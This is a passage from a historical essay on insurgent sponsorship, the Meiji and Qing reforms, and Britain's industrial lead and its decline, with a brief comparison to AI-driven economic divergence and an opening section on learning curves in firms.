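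The Greek civil war is the standard example of an insurgency that collapsed after losing its sponsor. From 1946 Greek communists fought the government from bases in the northern mountains. Yugoslavia gave them weapons, training and refuge, and Albania gave somewhat less. When the Greek army drove them from their positions in 1948, they crossed the border, regrouped and came back. Then Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, quarrelled with Stalin, and the Greek communists took Stalin's side. Tito closed the border in July 1949, and the war ended within months.

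The communists were already in trouble before the border closed. In late 1947 they had begun to hold ground like a regular army, with about 20,000 lightly armed troops. The government's army grew from about 90,000 men in 1946 to nearly 200,000 in 1949, with American weapons and, from early 1949, a much better commander. Connable and Libicki note that the insurgents were on the defensive by early summer. The closure probably hastened a defeat that was already likely, since the communists could no longer retreat, recover and return as they had the year before.

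### Bought and captured weapons

A weaker side can sometimes get modern weapons without a sponsor. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia spent years buying rifles and artillery from European traders, paying partly in ivory and gold. Italy itself had supplied thousands of the rifles when it considered him an ally. On 1 March 1896, near Adwa, his army of about 100,000, most of whom had firearms, defeated around 17,000 Italian-led troops and killed roughly 6,000. By contrast, the poorly armed Mahdists killed only 48 of Kitchener's men at Omdurman two years later.

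Menelik was a ruler rather than a guerrilla, and his large state could tax trade and assemble a huge army, which few insurgents can do. He did not depend on one patron, but many of his weapons came through a port that France controlled, and France was glad to see Italy fail. In October 1896 Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence, though it kept its colony in neighbouring Eritrea.

Fidel Castro's rebels in Cuba also won with little foreign help. He landed in December 1956 with 82 men and lost most of them within days. In the summer of 1958 about 300 guerrillas held off an offensive by some 10,000 soldiers and captured many of their weapons. Exiles sent money, and sympathisers elsewhere in Latin America sent some arms. But the weakness of the dictator, Fulgencio Batista, helped the rebels more. His officers were deserting him, and the United States had stopped sending him weapons in March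 1958. Castro's comrade Che Guevara later tried the same method in Bolivia against a government that was not collapsing, and Bolivian soldiers killed him in 1967.

Eritrean rebels fought Ethiopia for thirty years, much of that time without the support of a major state. After the Soviet Union began arming Ethiopia in 1977, they relied largely on captured weapons, which they repaired in workshops hidden in the mountains. Eritreans abroad sent money, and supplies came in through Sudan. In March 1988 the rebels overran an Ethiopian army headquarters at Afabet and took tanks and artillery. They won in 1991, after Moscow had cut its aid to Ethiopia. The Cuban government had also lost foreign support shortly before it fell, so even these two insurgencies benefited from a great power's decision.

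### What sponsors want in return

Insurgents who depend on a sponsor may have to fight for its aims. In 1954 China and the Soviet Union pressed the Vietnamese communists to accept half the country, although the communists had just defeated France. China cut its rifle deliveries from about 220,000 in 1968 to 140,000 in 1969. By then China and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals competing to supply North Vietnam, which could play them off against each other, an advantage few insurgents have had.

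UNITA, an Angolan movement led by Jonas Savimbi, had help from at least a dozen governments, but none stayed fully committed. It lost Zambia's support after attacking a railway that carried Zambian trade. China gave it some training and a few weapons, then helped other groups. When Portugal gave up Angola in 1975, South Africa invaded on UNITA's side, but Soviet tanks and Cuban troops kept a rival movement, the MPLA, in power. UNITA later received American aid and sold diamonds to pay for the war, which ended only after government troops killed Savimbi in 2002. Connable and Libicki blame UNITA's failure largely on its unreliable sponsors.

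Lawrence notes that a sponsor may back insurgents only to disrupt an opponent or force concessions from it, not to help them win. In the early 1970s Iran and the United States armed Kurdish rebels in Iraq. A congressional inquiry later found that both sponsors wanted enough fighting to drain Iraq's resources, but not a Kurdish victory. After Iraq gave way to Iran in a border dispute in March 1975, Iran cut off the Kurds. Their revolt collapsed within weeks, and more than 100,000 Kurds fled across the border.

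## Meiji Japan and Qing China: two answers to Western technological superiority

Unlike most insurgents, a state that trails a stronger rival can reorganise its whole government to catch up. Qing China and Japan both attempted this in the second half of the nineteenth century, after Western powers had used warships to force humiliating treaties on them. Japan defeated China in 1895, fighting largely with foreign-built ships. By 1911 Japan had recovered the powers it had signed away in the treaties, but China did not recover the last of its own until the 1940s.

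### What the treaties took away

Britain, then the leading industrial country, went to war with China in 1839 after a Chinese official destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. British steamships could tow heavily armed sailing ships up rivers, and Chinese war junks could do little to stop them. In 1842 China gave up Hong Kong and opened Shanghai and four other ports to British trade. British and French troops captured Beijing in a second war, from 1856 to 1860. Russia took advantage of that war to obtain 600,000 square kilometres of Chinese territory north of the Amur River.

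Japan had more warning, because its rulers learned of China's defeat about a decade before Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, in July 1853. Perry demanded that Japan open its ports, and the shogun, the most powerful of Japan's lords, gave way. Two southern domains, Satsuma and Choshu, resisted longer. In 1863 British ships bombarded Kagoshima, Satsuma's capital, because Satsuma samurai had killed a British merchant. Choshu had been firing on foreign ships in the strait of Shimonoseki, and in 1864 a British, French, Dutch and American fleet destroyed its guns. Both domains then began buying weapons from the foreigners.

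Historians call the agreements that China and Japan signed in these years the unequal treaties. They exempted foreigners from the local courts, so a British sailor accused of murder in Yokohama faced a British judge. They also fixed import duties, eventually at about 5 per cent in both countries, so neither government could protect a new cotton mill with a high tariff or raise much money at its ports. Most of the treaties promised each Western country any privilege that another obtained, which made it hard to bargain with those countries one at a time.

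### China's arsenals and shipyards

When the Western powers returned in 1856, China was already fighting the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864. The imperial court let provincial governors raise their own armies and pay for them with a new tax on goods in transit. The same governors then led the Self-Strengthening Movement of 1861 to 1895, which aimed to master Western weapons while leaving Chinese government and education largely unchanged.

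Qing China's factories were impressive for the time. The statesman Li Hongzhang founded the Jiangnan arsenal in Shanghai in 1865 around an American firm's machine shop (Elman 2004, *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*). It built eleven ships between 1868 and 1876. The largest, from 1872, had 26 guns and 1,800 horsepower. Yokosuka, Japan's leading dockyard, finished its largest wooden warships only in 1887 and 1888, and they had 12 guns and 1,622 horsepower.

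The arsenal found it harder to keep up with Europe. By the end of 1873 it had made 4,200 Remington rifles, which were worse than imported ones and cost more. European navies were moving to steel, armour and more efficient engines. Chinese coal and iron lay far inland, and imported steel was expensive. The arsenal gave up building warships in 1885.

The navy yard at Fuzhou, which French engineers helped set up from 1866, was larger still, with 3,000 workers at its peak. It launched 15 ships between June 1869 and February 1874, then carried on without foreign technicians, as its founder had planned. Over the next 23 years it completed only 19 more, as its funds shrank and its management got worse. In 1884, during a war with France, French ships attacked eleven Chinese warships anchored there. They sank nine, killed about 3,000 people and wrecked the yard in under an hour, according to The China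 Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* (2023). China's other regional fleets did not come to help.

The Fuzhou shipyard depended on customs duties and provincial taxes, and its income repeatedly fell short. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, explain that the court needed provincial reformers but also feared them. Provinces could not set up new administrative bodies without Beijing's approval, and the court quietly encouraged conservative scholars to criticise powerful governors. In 1874 senior officials disagreed over whether to prioritise the coast or the land frontier with Russia. In 1877, after local unrest, the authorities tore up China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line. Even students at the Jiangnan arsenal practised essays for the civil service examinations, which offered a more prestigious career than engineering.

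### Japan's reforms after 1868

Japan began with a much weaker central government than China's. The shogun directly ruled about 15 per cent of the country, and some 260 lords governed the rest, each with his own army, taxes and laws. In 1868 Satsuma, Choshu and two other domains overthrew the shogun in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. They had campaigned against foreigners but began copying them once in power.

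The new government replaced the domains with prefectures in 1871, made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. It also disarmed the samurai, the hereditary warriors, and converted their rice stipends into government bonds.

A land tax paid for much of this. Farmers had owed a share of each harvest, but from 1873 landowners paid 3 per cent of the assessed value of their land every year. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) traces the idea to an official who had translated a book on economics, and estimates that by 1884 Japan raised eight times as much tax per person as China.

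Many Japanese hated the reforms. As many as 100,000 farmers joined some of the uprisings of the 1870s. In a few places a rumour spread that the government was draining people's blood and sending it down the telegraph wires to foreigners. In 1877 disaffected samurai rebelled in Satsuma itself. The government crushed these revolts and executed many of the ringleaders, but it also cut the land tax to 2.5 per cent.

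The Meiji government hired about 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers, for an average of four years each. In 1871 it sent around a hundred officials and students on the Iwakura Mission, which spent nearly two years studying the United States and Europe. Several of the most powerful men in the government went too, so the people who decided on reforms had seen foreign factories and schools for themselves.

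### Why China's ironclads lost

When China and Japan went to war over Korea in July 1894, China seemed to have the stronger navy. Its northern fleet had become the most powerful in Asia after the government ordered 12 warships from Germany and Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qing dynasty naval defeat 'a warning' for PLA*. Two of them, the *Dingyuan* and the *Zhenyuan*, were ironclads with thicker armour than any Japanese ship. The table compares one of these ironclads with two of the Japanese cruisers they met in battle.

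| | *Dingyuan* (China) | *Matsushima* (Japan) | *Yoshino* (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Germany | France | Britain |
| Entered service | 1885 | 1892 | 1893 |
| Displacement (tons) | About 7,300 | About 4,200 | About 4,200 |
| Top speed (knots) | About 15 | About 16 | 23 |
| Heaviest guns | Four 12-inch | One 12.6-inch | Four 6-inch |
| Quick-firing guns of 4.7 inches or more | None | 12 | 12 |

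The Chinese and Japanese fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September 1894. China lost five ships and Japan none. Japanese shells hit China's two ironclads hundreds of times without piercing their main armour. The giant guns that Japan had bought to sink them fired only about a dozen shots and did little damage. But the faster Japanese ships circled the Chinese line. Their quick-firing guns, which crews could reload much faster than older guns of the same size, set Chinese ships on fire and sank the more lightly protected ones.

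The Chinese ships were bigger but older. Guns like those on the *Yoshino* came into wide use only around 1890, and the northern fleet had bought no large warship since 1888. In 1891 the finance ministry suspended purchases of foreign ships and guns for two years. The court was also spending naval funds on a palace for the Empress Dowager Cixi, though historians disagree about how much. In 1893 Japan's emperor gave up part of his household budget, and officials a tenth of their salaries, to pay for warships.

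China could make some of the rapid-firing guns its ironclads lacked. By 1892 the Jiangnan arsenal had produced ten that fired 40-pound shells and were roughly the size of Japan's 4.7-inch guns. Buying or making more of them would have cost far less than another ironclad.

The ironclads survived the battle but were lost after defeats on land. Early in 1895 Japanese troops captured forts around the harbour of Weihaiwei, where the fleet had taken refuge, and turned the forts' guns on it. Torpedo boats crippled the *Dingyuan*, and Japan took the *Zhenyuan* for its own navy. Elman cites the historian Allen Fung, who found that Chinese soldiers were well equipped early in the war. But Japanese troops were better trained and outnumbered them at the major battles. China had about ten times as many people as Japan, but it fought mainly with Li Hongzhang's regional forces, while Japan had a national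 army.

After the defeat, Chinese reformers and foreign missionaries concluded that the whole Self-Strengthening Movement had failed. Elman warns against such "failure narratives" because they start from the result of one war and look for weaknesses that explain it. A visitor to both countries' shipyards in 1875 would have had good reason to think China was ahead. Elman's evidence makes it hard to believe that Chinese culture or learning could not handle modern machinery. It is a weaker defence of the Chinese government, since Fuzhou's fleet fought alone against France in 1884 and the northern fleet fought almost alone against Japan ten years later.

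### Did translated books make Japan industrialise?

Juhász and colleagues think Japan industrialised because its government made Western technical knowledge available in Japanese. By their count of library catalogues, 84 per cent of the world's technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

Translation into Japanese was difficult because the language had no words for things such as steam engines. If every translator had invented his own, readers would have been confused. Government translators made new words from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. Their word for the telegraph, *denshin*, combines "electric" and "message". Official English–Japanese dictionaries spread these words from 1862. Before that, when an adviser to the lord of Satsuma wanted to read an English book on cotton spinning, it took a year to have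 it translated into Dutch, which he knew.

The Japanese translated only 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 they had translated 608. Of the translators Juhász and colleagues identified for 1870 to 1885, 74 per cent worked for the government. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because rivals could paraphrase them and sell the result.

To test whether the books helped, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of 460 English-language technical manuals with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Manuals on textile yarn shared many terms with the patents, while manuals on charcoal shared few. Yarn makers therefore presumably had much to learn from British inventions. Juhász and colleagues then examined export growth in 71 Japanese industries between the early 1880s and about 1910.

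Japanese industries that could learn more from the patents grew faster. If an industry was one standard deviation higher on this measure, its exports grew 12 percentage points faster a year, and its productivity 1.2 points faster. In the late 1870s, these industries' exports had grown more slowly than others'. A clear benefit appeared only in the growth figures up to 1895, after Japan had built up a large technical library. The result also held when Juhász and colleagues left out textiles, Japan's most successful modern industry.

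The timing is good evidence that neither opening to trade in 1858 nor changing the government in 1868 was enough. But much else changed in the 1880s. Compulsory schooling was producing its first large groups of literate workers, and because Japan's currency was based on silver, the falling price of silver made Japanese exports cheaper in Europe and America. The study also measures what each industry could have learned, not which books its managers read. This keeps the results from merely reflecting the government's choice of promising industries, but it means the link between the books and the factories is indirect.

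Juhász and colleagues report that countries speaking English, French, German or Italian followed a pattern similar to Japan's, though mainly in comparison with other countries. The study's estimates add up to an advantage of only about 0.8 percentage points a year for these countries, compared with 12 for Japan. Having the books available cannot by itself explain such a large effect in Japan, although Japan also had more catching up to do.

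Translation also explains little about the war of 1894–95, because Japan's best ships came from foreign yards and its new industries were only beginning to benefit from the books when the war broke out. China's Communist government had published more than 30,000 technical books by the early 1960s, but rapid growth did not come until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues accept that such books were necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient.

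### Did China's size make reform harder?

Koyama and colleagues think a country's size affects how it responds to a threat. In their model, a country is a line with possible enemies at either end. A government's power weakens with distance from its base, and the cost of that power rises with its square. They give Japan a length of 2 and China a length of 18, to match its eighteen main provinces. Each unit of length provides 10 in taxes, and every government has a fixed cost of 10.

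Suppose enemies of strength 5 appear at both ends of Japan. If two governments share the country, each collects 10 but must spend about 11 on defence and running costs, so both go bankrupt. A single government collects 20 and spends about 17, so it survives. Japan therefore has good reason to unite.

Now suppose China already faces an enemy of strength 20 on its northern frontier, and another of strength 10 arrives on its southern coast. A single government would collect 180 in revenue but need about 686 to defend both frontiers from one base. Two governments, each defending its own frontier, would need about 61, but their power would reach less than a quarter of the country. The rest would have no authority strong enough to survey land, build railways or put down riots, so reform would first require extending government there, which would be costly.

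This fits much of the history. Japan's domains could not each afford modern defences, while China's coastal provinces took over much of the response to the Western navies. Koyama and colleagues see a parallel in the ninth century, when Viking raids helped unite England but attacks from several directions broke up the much larger Carolingian Empire. However, they chose the model's numbers for illustration and do not claim that it predicts whether reforms will succeed. The model also allows for very small countries to collapse, which fits Korea and Vietnam, but a theory in which middle-sized countries succeed while larger and smaller ones fail is hard to test on a handful of cases.

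Size also affected taxation. Sng and Moriguchi find that before 1850 China already taxed its people less than Japan did and provided fewer local public goods per person. The eight-to-one gap of 1884 is probably too large, because Chinese provinces hid some of their income. When reforms encouraged them to declare it, reported revenue rose from 105 million taels of silver in 1903 to 235 million in 1908. But Beijing could not spend the hidden income. China's reported revenue in 1884 was worth about 107 million yen, roughly comparable with Japan's, and it had to govern ten times as many people.

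A difference in ambition is a less convincing explanation. A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* criticises his emphasis on the Japanese state's wish to develop the country, since individual policymakers elsewhere in Asia, including Li Hongzhang, wanted the same. Japan's leaders did agree more on the need for reform, perhaps because they saw that such a small country could easily become a colony. Li had to persuade a court that could still hope to survive without changing much.

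Luck helped Japan too. China was the richer market and drew most of the Western powers' attention. The American Civil War kept the United States busy soon after Perry's visit. Japan's civil war of 1868–69 killed thousands, while the Taiping Rebellion in China killed millions. At the Yalu, the Chinese admiral was injured in the first minutes and could no longer direct his fleet properly.

This luck would not have produced a national army or reliable revenue. Japan's ability to tax the whole country and spend the money on common defence best explains why it won in 1895, and its smaller size made that easier. Translation probably contributed more to the industrial growth that followed.

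### How long Japan needed to end the treaties

On 16 July 1894, nine days before Japan and China began fighting, Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan. The change took effect in 1899, 41 years after the main treaties. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, 53 years after those treaties. China recovered its tariff autonomy between 1928 and 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up their legal privileges there only in 1943.

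Japan won the British concession before it had shown it could defeat anyone at sea. Western diplomats had long refused to place their citizens under Japanese courts until the country had laws they recognised. By 1894 Japan had a constitution and was completing new legal codes. Britain also wanted a friendly power in East Asia to counter Russia. Japan had still not caught up technologically, and it kept ordering its battleships from British yards for another decade.

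Japan could not yet resist several great powers at once. In the peace treaty of April 1895, China ceded Taiwan and the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria to Japan and agreed to pay it 200 million taels. Within a week Russia, Germany and France demanded that Japan return Liaodong, and Japan complied in exchange for another 30 million taels.

Rivalry among Western powers made it easier for China and Japan to catch up. French engineers helped build both the Fuzhou and Yokosuka shipyards, and the British firm Armstrong sold cruisers to both sides of the Sino-Japanese War. A government that refused to sell would have lost the business to another country without keeping the technology out of Asia.

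Japan soon used its new strength against weaker neighbours. In 1876, after sending a warship that exchanged fire with Korean forts, it made Korea sign an unequal treaty of its own. Japanese residents of Korea were no longer subject to Korean courts, and Japanese goods entered duty-free. Japan annexed the country in 1910, a year before it regained control of its tariffs.

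## British industrialization: a lead that grew for decades and then closed

Britain made about 2 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 23 per cent in 1880. By 1913 its share had fallen to 14 per cent, and the United States and Germany each made more. The lead grew for over a century because machines brought cheaper coal, better mechanics and larger markets, which made the next machines more profitable. It closed once the machines were good enough to be profitable in other countries, some of them much larger than Britain.

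### Cheap coal, high wages and machines

In VoxEU's *Why was industrial revolution British*, the economic historian Robert Allen attributes the lead to cheap coal and high wages. London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700. By about 1600, firewood and charcoal cost twice as much there as coal per unit of heat, so households switched to coal and the mines expanded. Overseas trade meanwhile made British wages the highest in the world.

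Suppose a steam-driven machine saves 100 days' labour a year and burns four tons of coal. If a day's labour costs one shilling and a ton of coal costs five, the owner saves 100 shillings in wages and spends 20 on coal, which leaves 80 towards the price of the machine. If labour costs half a shilling a day and coal costs fifteen shillings a ton, he saves 50 shillings in wages but spends 60 on coal, so he would lose money even if the machine were free.

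The spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, was powered by hand and needed no coal, but it was worth buying only where wages were high. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculates that it was profitable in Britain but not in France or India. John Holker, an English exile working for the French government, took a jenny to France in 1771. By the late 1780s France had 900 jennies, while England had over 20,000. In the 1780s the French government also backed an English-style ironworks in Burgundy and hired experienced English engineers, but the ironworks failed commercially because French coal was too expensive.

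Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, admires Allen's work but doubts this theory. The historian Jane Humphries objected that most spinners were women and children, who earned far less than the men in Allen's wage figures. Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, replied with evidence that women's wages rose around 1700, which made spinning machines more worthwhile. France might also have used few jennies because it lacked good mechanics. But the Burgundy ironworks lost money despite having good engineers, which supports Allen's view that prices mattered, at least for coal.

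Once Britain was using machines, each improvement helped the next. The first steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, and drier mines produced more coal. John Wilkinson's method of boring cannon, patented in 1774, led to cylinders accurate enough for James Watt's better engine. Engine workshops trained mechanics who then opened their own workshops, so a Manchester mill owner could find parts and repairs nearby. The navy and the Navigation Acts, which kept foreigners out of colonial trade, helped merchants sell the growing output abroad. By the 1830s cotton goods made up almost half of British exports.

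The same engineers also made their machines useful to foreigners. Early eighteenth-century engines burned 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, and those of the mid-nineteenth century burned only 2. Producing one horsepower for 3,000 hours a year therefore took about 60 tons of coal at first and less than 3 later. If coal cost ten shillings a ton more in France than in Britain, that added £30 a year per horsepower to the cost of running an old engine, but only a little over £1 for a new one.

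### Britain's share of world manufacturing

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, including handmade goods. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives most of the figures in this table.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
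| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The early figures for Asia are the least reliable, because nobody counted what millions of village weavers produced and Bairoch had to infer it. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* calls his data "far from perfect" but treats the basic trends as reliable. Even the later European figures vary between sources. The Modern History Sourcebook puts Germany's share in 1913 at 17.7 per cent, three percentage points above Bairoch's estimate, though its figure for Britain is almost the same as his.

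Britain was much less dominant in total output, which also includes farming and services. Angus Maddison's estimates put its share of world output at about 3 per cent in 1700, 5 per cent in 1820, 9 per cent in 1870 and 8 per cent in 1913.

### The bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

British governments tried for more than a century to keep industrial knowledge at home. An Act of 1718 punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers. Parliament banned the export of cotton tools in 1774 and of many iron and steel tools in 1785, and in 1799 it made recruiting coal miners an offence. According to an official notice in The Gazette, the ban covered models and plans as well as machines, and anyone who brought a successful case could keep half of what the offender forfeited. A captain who knowingly carried forbidden tools had to pay £100.

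Samuel Slater got round these laws by memorising what he needed. He had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill owned by a partner of Richard Arkwright, who had patented a water-powered spinning machine. In 1789, aged 21, Slater sailed to the United States without any written plans, reportedly disguised as a farm worker. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, had bought American copies of Arkwright's machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them with local craftsmen, and their mill at Pawtucket began spinning in December 1790.

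Britain still had far more cotton spindles long after that. American mills had about 31,000 at the end of 1809, while a British count in 1811 found about 4.7 million.

In the late 1790s Lieven Bauwens, a manufacturer from Ghent, smuggled spinning machines out of Britain in pieces and recruited workers to run them. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, moved to what is now Belgium and began building wool-spinning machines there in 1799. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that foreign buyers often made little progress with machines or designs alone and also wanted experienced British workers.

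Stopping those workers was very difficult. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had left England with his cutlery tools. When customs officers in Boston asked how he had got out without swearing a false oath, he answered with the poet Samuel Butler's line that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

A committee on artisans and machinery reported in May 1824, according to Hansard, and Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating that year. From 1825 the government could license exports of machinery, but it kept refusing licences for many textile machines. A British mechanic could now legally move to Belgium, import British machine tools and build the spinning machines that could not be exported from Britain. Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, complained that the export ban sacrificed machine makers' interests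 to those of the manufacturers who used the machines. Parliament ended the export ban in 1843. Jeremy concludes that the policy had become steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

British competition may have held followers back more than British secrecy did. In 2018 the economist Réka Juhász examined the blockade of the Napoleonic Wars, which kept British yarn out of some parts of France better than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity. French manufacturers could evidently get the machines, but they struggled to profit from them while cheaper British yarn was on sale.

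### How the United States and Germany overtook Britain

In the late nineteenth century, other countries often made better use of British inventions than Britain did. In 1879 two English cousins, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, demonstrated a way to make good steel from iron ore that contained phosphorus. Germany had such ore in Lorraine, which it had taken from France in 1871, and its steelmakers quickly bought rights to the process. In 1913 the United States made about 32 million tons of steel, Germany 18 million and Britain 8 million.

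William Perkin discovered the first successful synthetic dye in London in 1856. German firms then hired many university chemists and set up laboratories to search systematically for new dyes. By 1913 they made more than 80 per cent of the world's supply. Germany's output of electrical equipment was also more than twice Britain's. British law had let towns buy out private electricity companies on terms that discouraged investment, and around 1914 Greater London still had 65 suppliers using ten different frequencies.

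Population explains much of the change in national totals. Macmillan also prints Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. In 1913 the United States stood at 126, Britain at 115 and Germany at 85. Americans thus manufactured only about 10 per cent more per person than Britons, but there were more than twice as many of them. Germany overtook Britain in total manufacturing output although it still produced about a quarter less per person.

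British industry was also still growing. The Modern History Sourcebook's figures show its output doubling between 1865–74 and 1905–13, while Germany's quadrupled.

### Gerschenkron on the advantages of coming late

*Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) argues that late industrialisers follow a different path from the leader. A country far behind can see what industry has done for others, which creates political pressure for change. It can also borrow technology that the leader spent decades developing. It lacks the leader's savings, skilled workers and entrepreneurs, but can find substitutes for them. In Germany, large banks financed industry. In Russia, which was further behind, the state drove much of the industrialisation and forced the population to consume less.

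Gerschenkron expected countries that industrialized later to grow in faster spurts, build larger plants and put more into steel and machinery than into consumer goods. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, admires the theory but thinks Gerschenkron paid too little attention to who controls the state and to the many countries that failed to develop.

Those failures were common in the nineteenth century. Agustín Bénétrix and his co-authors find that manufacturing output per person tended to grow faster in less industrialised countries only between 1920 and 1990. Before then, being behind was generally no advantage. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) lists weak education, poor management and machines that do not suit local firms among the obstacles to adopting foreign technology. Unlike most poor countries, Germany had good schools, plentiful coal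 and a government able to protect its manufacturers with tariffs.

### Why India did not catch up

India was a net exporter of textiles in 1800 but a net importer by 1833. Many Indian historians have blamed British rule. Deshbandhu College teaches in a history lecture that British goods sold under colonial conditions drove Indian manufacturers into farming and other badly paid work. In 1813 Britain charged duties of up to 85 per cent on Indian cotton cloth, while British cloth entered India almost duty-free. In 1882 the colonial government abolished its remaining duties on cotton imports under pressure from Lancashire, and in the 1890s it taxed Indian mills to offset a new tariff.

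Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005), in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent*, argue that India's textile industry began to decline before British factories could have caused it. After the Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century, war and drought reduced harvests. Food became more expensive, so weavers needed higher wages and their cloth became less competitive. In their account, cheap factory-made goods became the main cause of the decline only after about 1810.

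Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person fell from 7 to 2 in India between 1750 and 1913, and from 8 to 3 in China, most of which Britain never governed. Colonial rule was therefore probably not the main reason hand production lost ground. The historian Tirthankar Roy also thinks the usual figures exaggerate the loss in India, where many hand weavers survived by using cheap factory yarn.

British policy better explains why India built so little modern industry to replace what it lost. Indian businessmen opened mills in Bombay from the 1850s with British machinery, and by 1914 the country had one of the world's largest cotton industries. But they could not vote for a tariff like those that protected American and German steelmakers. Nor did India have a government like Japan's, which put public money into translating technical books. A different government would have had reason to try to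 make India rich, though it might not have succeeded.

### An empire, but no command over other industrial powers

By 1913 Britain governed almost a quarter of the world's people. Steamships, railways and machine guns helped it conquer and hold this empire, as they had in Sudan.

Britain had much less power over European states. In July 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight more than Denmark. Prussia and Austria invaded the following February. Britain then made about four times as many manufactured goods as all the German states together, but it could have sent only around 20,000 soldiers, and France refused to join. Britain stayed out of the war, and Denmark lost two-fifths of its territory.

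A government determined to dominate Europe could have used more of Britain's industry to build an army. But British voters and taxpayers had little wish to fund one, and merchants gained more from selling to Germans and Americans than from fighting them. British investors also helped finance the American railways, which opened up a larger market than Britain's. Britain's industrial lead was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage, though that distinction may have meant little to the people Britain conquered.

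### The British case in arguments about AI

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) asks whether AI could cause another. It ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024 and China's was $9 billion, though the paper also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. In May 2025 the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

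The economists do not discuss how Britain lost its lead. In Bairoch's figures, Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from 23 per cent in 1750 to 62 per cent in 1900, but Britain's share had already begun to fall by then. The gap between industrial countries and the rest lasted, but Britain did not stay ahead of Germany. If AI follows the same pattern, both the United States and China could pull away from countries that hardly use it. The economists cite an estimate that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of generative AI use in 2024.

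They also report that the best models of the seventh-ranked country, Israel, were only 11 months behind the American frontier. By that measure, AI has spread far faster than cotton mills did. But nobody can make an advanced chip the way Slater rebuilt a spinning machine, with the help of local craftsmen. Almost all Chinese models have relied on American hardware, which the United States has restricted since 2022. Yet the United States is seeking dominance partly by exporting its technology, as Britain did after 1843. The economists mostly leave aside AI that could do every human task, which is the kind most likely to produce a lasting lead.

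Forethought says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, or a third as much as the rest of the world. If that ratio rose eightfold, the US share would be 73 per cent, close to Forethought's figure.

On Maddison's estimates, however, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold only if the comparison starts in 1500, more than two centuries before the first cotton mills. It roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. With that increase, the same calculation would give the United States about 52 per cent of world output, barely above the half that Forethought thinks a country would need to outgrow all the others. Starting in 1820 would give about 38 per cent.

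## Increasing returns in firms: learning curves, network effects and platform monopolies

Britain's industrial lead grew because each improvement made the next one cheaper or more profitable. A firm's lead can also reinforce itself, either because the firm learns to make its product more cheaply as it makes more, or because each new customer makes the product more useful to the others. Google has led internet search for two decades partly for such reasons. But Nokia and Myspace seemed to have similar advantages, and both lost their markets within a few years.

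### Learning by making more

A factory's engineers find and fix faults as they produce, so unit costs tend to fall. Economists call this learning by doing. They usually assume that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total made so far, doubles. If a chip costs C when a firm has made its first million, it costs C × Q⁻ᵇ when the firm has made Q million. The learning rate, or the fall in cost with each doubling, is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. If the rate is 20 per cent, b is about 0.32, and the cost of a $10 chip falls like this:

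| Chips made so far (millions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip | $10.00 | $8.00 | $6.40 | $5.12 | $4.10 |

A leader that has made eight million chips can profitably sell more at $7, while a follower that has made one million would lose $3 on each. The leader therefore gets more orders and learns more. But each doubling of total output takes twice as many chips as the one before. If both firms make another eight million, the leader's cost per chip falls to $4.10 and the follower's to $4.93. The follower's cost is then 20 per cent higher than the leader's, down from 95 per cent. To keep its original advantage, the leader would have to go on making eight times as many chips as the follower.

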